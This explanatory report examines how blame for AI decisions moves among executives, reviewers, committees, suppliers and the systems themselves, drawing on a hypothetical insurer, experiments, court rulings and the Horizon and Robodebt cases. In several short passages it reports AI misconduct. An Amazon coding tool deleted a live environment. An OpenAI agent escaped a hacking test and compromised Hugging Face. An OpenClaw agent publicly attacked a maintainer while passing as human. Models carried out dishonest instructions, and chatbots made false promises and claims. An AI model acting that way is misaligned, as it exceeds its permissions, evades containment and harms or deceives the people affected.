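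Business owners may lack technical knowledge, but a more basic weakness is that they may not use the authority they have. Most of the 23 insurers in the FCA's 2025 review had named a senior manager for claims, but two had not, and the managers' formal statements of responsibilities did not always mention claims. In some firms, the minutes of claims meetings did not record the named manager questioning anything or making a decision. These managers had authority over claims, so a lack of authority cannot explain why some of them were so little involved. If an AI system saves £9 million by wrongly refusing claims, the head of claims has even less reason to examine its decisions.

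### The case for technology ownership

A chief operating officer has several advantages as an owner, including expertise. Technology staff can run the system on past claims, compare versions and work out whether the data or the model is at fault.

The technology owner's advantage is smaller when the model belongs to another company. Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" tool may not be realistic. The technology owner may then know little more than the head of claims about why the system refused a claim.

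A single owner can also keep one inventory of everything the firm uses. Suppose the insurer uses the same supplier's model to decide claims, detect fraud and sort complaints. If the claims department finds a fault, a technology owner can check the other two uses the same day, while three separate business owners might each have to discover it. The risk of such shared faults is growing as firms rely more on the same few suppliers. The three largest outside model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named in 2024, up from 18% two years earlier.

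Technology ownership also has few drawbacks for minor systems. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, a rating based on a use's size and importance. Giving each of these uses a separate business owner would add meetings without protecting many customers.

The strongest argument for a technology owner is the power to switch the system off. The chief operating officer controls the machines and gains nothing directly from the £9 million, so may be more willing than the head of claims to stop the system. The law firm Freshfields describes a draft report on AI in finance that includes both "kill switch" mechanisms, for immediate intervention, and "contest" mechanisms, which let people appeal or seek redress. At the insurer, technology staff would control the kill switch while the claims department handled appeals, so the people able to stop the system would not be the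 ones hearing objections that might justify stopping it.

Technology executives also have professional reasons to keep systems running. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee that a chief information officer weighs suppliers, backups and contracts to keep services reliable. Past UK enforcement has reinforced that priority. Addleshaw Goddard notes that earlier cases emphasized how firms govern the rollout and migration of IT systems, as in the case over the bank TSB's failed 2018 migration. A chief operating officer who has learned from such cases will worry first about outages.

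Turning off only the system's refusals would reduce this conflict. The insurer could agree in advance that the technology staff will do this if a recheck of 200 refusals finds more than, say, ten mistakes. The 68,000 claims the system approves each year would still take two days. The other 32,000 would go to staff to decide afresh, so the insurer would need enough staff to do this, and they would have to be free to disagree with the system.

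## How blame passes down to operators and reviewers

A firm that does not trust an AI system to decide alone usually assigns a person to oversee it. That person may catch the system's mistakes if they can decide each case afresh, but if they only approve what the system has already decided, they may catch very few and still be the first held responsible for them.

### From the system's refusal to the clerk's name

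Suppose the insurer responds to complaints by having one clerk approve every refusal before it goes out. The system refuses 32,000 claims a year, or 128 every working day, and about 20 of those 128 refusals are wrong. In a seven-hour day, the clerk has just over three minutes for each refusal.

Three minutes is too short for the clerk to read the file, check the policy terms and phone the policyholder. The screen shows the system's decision and a score but no reasons. The clerk can approve a refusal with one click, but to overturn it must write an explanation and get the consent of a team leader who has a claims budget to meet. The clerk approves nearly all refusals, although nobody has told the clerk to approve them without checking.

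When a journalist later uncovers the 5,000 wrongful refusals, the insurer's log shows the clerk's name beside almost every one, so an investigator who starts with the log will look at the clerk first. The decisions on the launch, the threshold and the staffing are scattered across old minutes and emails, and some of the people who made them have since left.

The insurer could have had a real review. At 20 minutes a file, 128 refusals take about 43 hours, which is a day's work for six clerks, but the head of claims chose to employ only one.

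### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an AI accident, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how designers divide control between people and machines and how journalists report accidents.

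One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made errors, but managers had also run the reactor for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging and ordered staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

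In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet flying from Brazil to France, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but that aircraft still had the old ones.

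Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Regulators certify the software on its own, although in flight it works only in combination with a crew. If the handover fails, the software has still met its standard, so the failure counts as the pilot's. The insurer's contract with its supplier could have the same effect if it guarantees only 95% agreement with staff, because any error that reaches a policyholder is then treated as one the clerk missed.

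Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the New York Times headline attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians had almost no way to tell the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are more exposed to blame when an accident makes the news immediately and they knew something was wrong. These few famous accidents were chosen to explain the concept, so they don't show how often operators are blamed.

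### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver at the wheel, was supposed to watch the software and take over in an emergency. Elish recounts that within days, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

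The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its November 2019 final report that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency but had not designed the software to alert the driver to one. In late 2017 it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

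The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez looking at a phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also criticized Arizona's oversight of the tests.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

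Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part, because a driver who was watching the road could have braked. But inattention was predictable in that job. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less alert as automation increases, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed. Individuals at Uber made that decision and decided that the software did not need to sound an alarm. The safety board examined those decisions as the company's conduct, and only the driver faced criminal charges.

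### Whether human oversight can work

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume, without evidence, that people can do this well. Green thinks that people mostly can't, so the policies make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when the tools fail.

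One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a mistaken facial recognition match. Detectives were supposed to treat a match as a lead and investigate further, so the department could describe the arrest as poor detective work. That description was accurate but incomplete, and it drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

Workload is part of the trouble. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as quoted in Noor Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025).

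Defenders of oversight can reply that this is an argument against bad working conditions. Six clerks with 20 minutes a file would catch errors that one clerk with three minutes would miss. Without a reviewer, nobody could reverse a refusal before it took effect. Aviation offers some support, since Elish acknowledges that flying has become significantly safer with highly automated aircraft, which still carry pilots. But few claims clerks have anything comparable to pilots' years of training, their legal authority over the aircraft, or the independent investigations of their accidents.

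Green concedes that oversight could perhaps be improved, so the disagreement is mostly about who has to prove that it works. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed oversight, and then to get public approval. A firm could easily gather evidence about its own oversight. For example, an insurer could slip 50 refusals it knew to be wrong into a clerk's review queue. If the clerk approved 45 of them, the head of claims would know that the review was failing, and could not blame the clerk for the next wrongful refusal without admitting to having known this.

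### What the EU AI Act requires

European lawmakers have sided with the defenders of human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the firms that supply these systems, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Providers have to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate".

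Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers, the firms that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention time for oversight, although "support" could be read to include it, and deployers remain free to organize their own staff.

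If a bank gave a loan reviewer three minutes a case and no power to overturn a decision, the bank could be in breach of the Act. A log full of hurried approvals would then be evidence against the bank as well as the reviewer. The Act's fines apply to "operators", which in this law means firms such as providers and deployers, not individual reviewers.

The rule on automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not do enough about design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies problems with enforcing a duty to make someone aware of something. A provider could perhaps comply by adding a paragraph to the user manual, which would not reduce a reviewer's workload. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*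 that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act's logging rules require these systems to record who confirmed each match. These records make it easier to find out what went wrong, but they also identify two more people who could be blamed.

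None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the requirements.

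### Whom people blame when a human works with an AI

The law decides who must oversee a system, but after a failure managers, journalists and colleagues also judge who is to blame. Psychologists had reason to expect them to blame the machine, because earlier studies had found that people distrust algorithms, readily blame them for mistakes, and tend to protect themselves when something goes wrong.

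Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people divide responsibility for a team's error in four online experiments with 1,801 English-speaking participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was human, and the other was randomly assigned to be an AI system or a second person. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants never learned which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the human member and 50 was an even split. In some versions, they imagined being that human.

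| Experiment | Participants | Who was judged | The team's error | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discrimination | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 | Another employee | Falsified client finances | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (same experiment) | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
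| 4 | 601 | Another employee | Discrimination | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (same experiment) | Oneself | Discrimination | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so most of these effects are moderate. In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, and the seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

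The researchers think people see an AI as less free to choose, and so look to the human as the one who could have acted otherwise. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as much more autonomous when the teammate was an AI, and this accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in responsibility. The remaining 7 points must have other causes. The researchers tested two possible causes, a threat to participants' sense of their own worth and a belief that the AI has less of a mind, but neither explained the effect.

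Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, most answers fell fairly close to an even split when both members were human, but answers spread about twice as widely in the more serious case when one member was an AI. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

The design also let participants divide responsibility only between the two team members, so nobody could assign any to the manager who set up the team, the bank or the supplier. Those are the parties this report's insurer would most need to hear about. The experiments therefore show which way blame moves between a reviewer and a machine, but not whether it moves away from executives. Nyilasy and colleagues did not publish their analysis plans in advance, and all four studies used imagined cases from one industry.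 An employee facing dismissal might be quicker to accuse the software than the participants were.

The researchers call the effect potentially positive, because somebody accepts responsibility that might otherwise fall to no one. They also warn that it could lead to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from failures. At the insurer, a clerk who feels at fault for a wrongful refusal may apologize, correct it and never report that the system produced 19 other wrongful refusals that day.

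### The Post Office and Horizon

The most serious British case of blame passing down to a system's users involved Horizon, accounting software without AI that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. It was supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu, and it had errors that could show money missing when none was. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were contractually expected to make up the shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

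Subpostmasters were in a worse position than the insurer's clerk because they could not see the underlying data that might have proved a shortfall false, and they had to confirm each period's accounts to keep trading. Their confirmation then became evidence against them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. The public inquiry heard of at least 59 people who had contemplated suicide, and its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

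The first volume of the inquiry's final report came out on July 8, 2025, and covers the harm to victims and their compensation. According to The Independent, Williams wrote in it that some senior and "not-so-senior" Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nonetheless maintained that the system was accurate.

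The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has left individual blame to its remaining volumes, which it intends to publish together. Their publication has been delayed repeatedly. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* describes delays to the warning letters that let people respond to criticism before publication. The volumes were still unpublished when Williams (2026) issued *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, a year to the day after the first volume. Other bodies have begun to act. In June 2026, a former general counsel who had led the Post Office's court case against subpostmasters, and who did not appear at the inquiry, was referred to a disciplinary council, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

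Subpostmasters began being held responsible in court for Horizon's errors more than 20 years before the inquiry could say which executives should have intervened. Horizon was ordinary software, so blame can pass down this way without AI. An organization only has to treat its records as reliable and its users as suspects. AI may make a false accusation harder to disprove. Experts eventually traced some of Horizon's false shortfalls to particular bugs, but a model that wrongly flags a claim as fraudulent may have no bug to find.

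### Amazon's coding tools

Engineers at a technology company have far more power over their tools than subpostmasters did, but the same question can arise about them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had had at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. In one, in December 2025, engineers let the company's Kiro tool change a system that customers used to track their costs. The tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

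Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's access permissions were broader than they should have been, that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected a single service in one region.

Amazon may well be right about the immediate cause, because a tool without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But "user error" covers several decisions by different people. Someone set the permissions, someone allowed an AI tool to inherit an engineer's access, and someone decided that one person's approval was enough for a change to a live system. Only the first is plausibly the mistake of the engineer using the tool, and even that depends on who controlled access.

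Amazon addressed the last of these decisions by requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution if the second engineer has the time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, both engineers will be blamed for the next outage.

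## How blame passes to committees, suppliers and the system itself

The insurer's executives can avoid answering for the 5,000 wrongful refusals by blaming the committee that approved the claims system, the supplier that built it, or the system itself, instead of the clerk. Each answer may be partly true, which helps it satisfy a board or a journalist.

### How organizations absorb blame

The term "accountability sink" comes from *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) by Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist. In Davies's account, people can answer for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. When an organization hands its decisions to fixed rules, no one is left who can answer for them. For example, a policyholder who phones an insurer about a refused claim reaches an agent who can read out the decision but can't change it or name anyone who could.

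Accountability sinks can be useful. A fixed rule protects junior staff from threats and bribes, and helps an insurer treat similar claims alike. But if the agent who hears an objection can't pass it to someone with the power to act on it, the insurer won't learn from its mistakes, however many policyholders complain.

Organizations can build accountability sinks without meaning to, but *The Blame Game* (2011), political scientist Christopher Hood's study of government, focuses more on people who avoid blame deliberately. Hood argues that because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, officeholders often do better by avoiding blame than by seeking credit. They can argue over the story after a failure (presentational strategies), arrange beforehand for somebody else to hold formal responsibility (agency strategies), or choose procedures that leave them few judgments to defend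 (policy strategies). An insurer that bought the same claims system as every other insurer would be using a policy strategy, since critics would have to attack the whole industry.

In 2022 the organizational researchers Mikko Vesa and Janne Tienari described an ideology they called rationalized unaccountability. As Nguyen and colleagues summarize it, organizations present AI as objective and independent of human influence, which shields the people behind it from consequences. An insurer does this when it tells customers "the system assesses every claim on its merits," even though people chose the system's objective, threshold and data.

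### Committees, charts and legal advice

Suppose a nine-member committee approves the claims system, and the minutes read "The committee noted the risks and approved the launch." The minutes record the date, the nine names and the decision, but not who relied on the 95% figure, who doubted it, or whether anyone asked about refusals. When a regulator questions the chief risk officer, the officer can truthfully say that the committee decided, which is the answer bankers gave after the 2008 crisis.

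Sharing a decision may also change what people are willing to choose. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had participants choose between $5 each for themselves and a stranger, and $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. When one person decided, 26% chose the unequal split. When two people decided and the unequal split required both to choose it, 65% chose it, although either could have blocked it alone. Each condition had only about 20 deciders, and they could not talk to each other as committee members can.

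Many firms try to prevent this with a responsibility chart, which lists tasks and marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each. A chart works if the accountable person can stop the task. But if the insurer makes the chief operating officer accountable for "model performance" and the head of claims accountable for "claims outcomes", each can refer a wrongful refusal to the other, because it falls under both. A chart also covers only the tasks that someone thought of, so if nobody listed rechecking refused claims, nobody will be accountable for it.

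Legal advice protects executives in a different way. If a lawyer confirms that the insurer may automate claims decisions, the chief operating officer can say that the company took advice. But the lawyer may never have considered whether the system refuses the right claims, because nobody asked. Legal privilege usually keeps the advice confidential, so policyholders can't check what the lawyer was asked.

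Committees are still useful, since nine people can spot a problem that one would miss. The insurer's minutes could record who proposed the launch, what evidence that person relied on and who objected. A regulator could then question one executive about the proposal.

### Contracts, indemnities and unseen updates

The insurer's contract with its supplier might guarantee that the system's decisions match those of staff in 95% of cases, and limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If the fees are £1 million and the wrongful refusals cost policyholders £10 million, the insurer can recover at most a tenth of the loss, and only if agreement falls below 95%. It could ask for an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses. Some AI suppliers offer indemnities against copyright claims, but these would not help here. Even an indemnity for the full £10 million would only determine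 who pays for the losses.

The insurer may have little power to get better terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the models, data and tools behind a product. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, and they can impose terms that disclaim responsibility. A customer that has built its operations around one model may have to retrain staff and rebuild software to switch to another.

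Suppliers also change their models after the sale. If an update improves results for most customers but cuts the insurer's agreement rate from 95% to 93%, the system makes 2,000 more errors a year. If all of these errors are wrongful refusals, policyholders lose another £4 million. The insurer might blame the update, while the supplier might blame the way the insurer connected the system to its files.

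Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which hospitals blame the wrong company. One supplier's software turns doctors' speech into medical records. Another supplier's software uses those records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the speech software worse at recognizing some medical terms in certain accents, so the sepsis warnings become less reliable. Several hospitals then drop the sepsis supplier, even though it had changed nothing. A replacement that uses the same records could fail in the same way.

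The researchers also compare market structures. A single company that owned every part could trace the fault more easily but would have little reason to admit it. Independent suppliers would be easier for a hospital to replace, but they might not know about one another. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes what Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", meaning that organizations can see little of a supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks appear only when parts from different companies work together, so no supplier could have warned the user about them. In hiring, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers and vendors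 can each claim to comply with the law while their combined system discriminates.

Legislators have made it harder for suppliers to avoid liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components. The paper also warns that recording a company as a system's owner doesn't by itself make the company responsible for layers it can't control.

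But a user can detect a change without seeing inside the model. The insurer could run the same 1,000 old claims through the system every week. If the number of decisions that differed from the staff's rose from 50 to 70, the insurer would know something had changed, even if the supplier had not announced an update. It could also demand notice of updates and the right to test them first. An executive who never asked for either would struggle to claim ignorance.

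### The system as the author of the decision

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

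In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The decision is famous for rejecting that argument, though the airline had put it more vaguely. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. It didn't ask who had launched the chatbot or checked its answers, because Moffatt's claim didn't depend on it.

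A German company made a fuller version of the argument in a case that the higher regional court in Hamm decided on May 12, 2026. Its chatbot had falsely told a user that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had given the answer, and that an outside firm had built and trained it using only accurate text. The court rejected all of these arguments. It found that the company had enough control over the chatbot, since it had stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and that it was also responsible for the contractor's work.

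The judgment is against the company, although the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), describes the doctors as liable. The doctors could face detention if the company culpably repeated the claims and a court chose detention to enforce the order. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Sixteen days later a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews had falsely associated publishers with subscription traps. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google denied adopting the third-party content as its own and argued that users could check the links. The court replied that the overviews were new statements attributable to Google. Google said it would appeal.

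A court can refuse to treat an AI system as responsible for its own statements and still not hold the company liable. In a Chinese case, a chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised compensation if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the court in Hangzhou held that an AI has no civil status and can't make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorized it to make one. The court applied a fault-based test and dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, and the judgment is final.

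In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. It may still present evidence that another person or company was at fault, so a firm can still blame its supplier. American courts have said less on the subject, and DLA Piper found no comparable US chatbot ruling by June 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a July ruling required Google to defend a case over false AI statements, but did not decide whether Google was liable.

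A firm can still blame the system in public. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. People at OpenAI had told it to find advanced exploits, reduced its refusals to carry out cyberattacks and relied on containment that failed. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, but a log like that may not show who decided what the agent could do.

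### Whether passing the blame works

The economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) tested delegation in *Self-Interest through Delegation* by giving some participants $10 that they could share with a stranger. Some chose the split themselves, while others hired an agent to choose it and could replace an agent who gave away too much. Strangers received significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing, and the people who hired the agents never had to choose a selfish split themselves.

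Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) measured blame in *Shifting the Blame*. One participant could split points equally, with five for each of four people, or unequally, with nine each for the chooser and one other person and one each for the remaining two. The chooser could also delegate the decision to the other person who stood to gain. Afterward, one of the two people who stood to lose could pay to take points away from the others. Punishment for the unequal split went mostly to whoever had chosen it, whether that was the first participant or the delegate. Participants also delegated more often when they could be punished, so many seem to have expected delegation to shift the blame.

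People can also delegate to AI. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one set, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie, only 12–16% chose full honesty.

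The language models also fully carried out dishonest instructions more often than human agents did, in well over half of cases compared with roughly 25–40%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An executive who wants lower claims costs can therefore set a target for an AI system and expect less resistance than from a human claims team.

Of these studies, only Bartling and Fischbacher's measured whether others punished the delegator less, and the delegate was human. Hamman and colleagues measured how much money strangers lost, and Köbis and colleagues measured what people ask a machine to do. In the loan-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI, so blaming a system may protect a firm less well than blaming another person. None of the experiments compared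 blaming a committee, a supplier and an AI. Participants who punished others in the laboratory also knew exactly who had made the decision, which outsiders rarely know about a company.

### Telling deliberate routing from drift

Suppose nobody at the insurer can say who is responsible for the refusals. The executives may have planned it that way, or the gap may have opened as staff left and the supplier changed its model. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish deliberate failures of accountability, such as shifting blame, from unconscious ones, such as deferring to a machine, and from those that happen by default, such as when the people running a system have never heard of the standards that apply to it.

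A missing name fits any of these explanations, but other evidence can help tell them apart. An investigator could check whether the insurer took the head of claims off the responsibility chart before or after the first complaints, and compare drafts of the minutes to see whether someone deleted an objection. If a lawyer wrote an unwelcome opinion, the investigator could ask who read it and whether anyone requested a final version. The investigator could also check whether any executive collected a bonus for the £9 million that the system saved, since that executive can't easily claim to have had no part in its decisions.

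Drift can also become deliberate. If the insurer's managers learn in March that nobody is checking refusals and still haven't assigned anyone by September, the original cause matters less. The best evidence is often what people did after a warning.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income checks to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the next six months, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The system would find A$13,000 of undeclared income, and the person would have to prove it wrong.

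The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

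The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Lawyers at Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet indicated that no change in the law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also advised that the method was unlawful. Social Services left that advice in draft, and the scheme kept running for more than a year.

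The split between departments may have begun as ordinary administration. Leaving the draft unfinished is harder to explain as unintentional, because officials had read a warning and knew what it implied. At least one official could see both sides of the split, since Kathryn Campbell led Human Services when the scheme began and took over Social Services in 2017.

| Who | What investigators found | Consequence |
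|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister | The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, which Morrison rejected | The public service's code of conduct did not apply to ministers |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services and then Social Services | 12 breaches of the code | Suspended without pay from a later post and resigned in 2023; the code allowed no penalty for former staff |
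| Renée Leon, head of Human Services from 2017 | 13 breaches of the code; Leon said she had acted as quickly as possible to end the scheme | Had already left, so no penalty under the code |
| Ten other officials | 72 breaches of the code | Penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions for those still employed |

The code findings came in September 2024, nine years after the proposal went to Cabinet. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had not properly stepped back from the decision despite a connection with one of the six. After an independent review, the anti-corruption commission announced in February 2025 that it would investigate.

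Taxpayers paid for the harm. A 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and canceled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers used the Royal Commission's evidence to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. That evidence existed while the scheme was running, but it took an inquiry with compulsory powers to uncover it.

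### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues claim that accountability can be impossible, based on 20 conditions they drew from papers and interviews. Of the 27 professionals they interviewed, 13 had technical roles, seven had legal roles and seven worked on both social and technical questions. Two conditions came only from the interviews. One was that professionals had no contact with the standards for their work, and the other was that nobody can punish an algorithm.

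The researchers turned the conditions into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts that made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

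The analysis found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, which had hundreds of contributors, no central way to stop an agent, and a license that disclaimed liability. It found no evidence of the other three, which concerned people deferring to the machine, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

The count overstates the difficulty. Three of the questions ask whether the AI can be held legally accountable, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand consequences. The answers would also be no for the insurer's claims system, even if a competent executive were accountable for every refusal. The researchers also chose the most autonomous publicly documented agent, which they acknowledge may have raised the score.

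Nguyen and colleagues also use "impossible" narrowly, to mean that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, which is nearly true by definition. They accept that a firm can fix some conditions with existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility, and that new rules or incentives could in principle change most of the others. Accountability is impossible under every arrangement only if the AI itself is supposed to bear it. For that case, they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where the AI can be used.

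In the matplotlib case, a rule requiring operators to register their agents could have identified the operator on the first day. The license would also have been a weak defense, since the maintainer had not agreed to it. Responsibility would have been even easier to assign for Robodebt, because identifiable officials had the power to stop the scheme and had received warnings about it.

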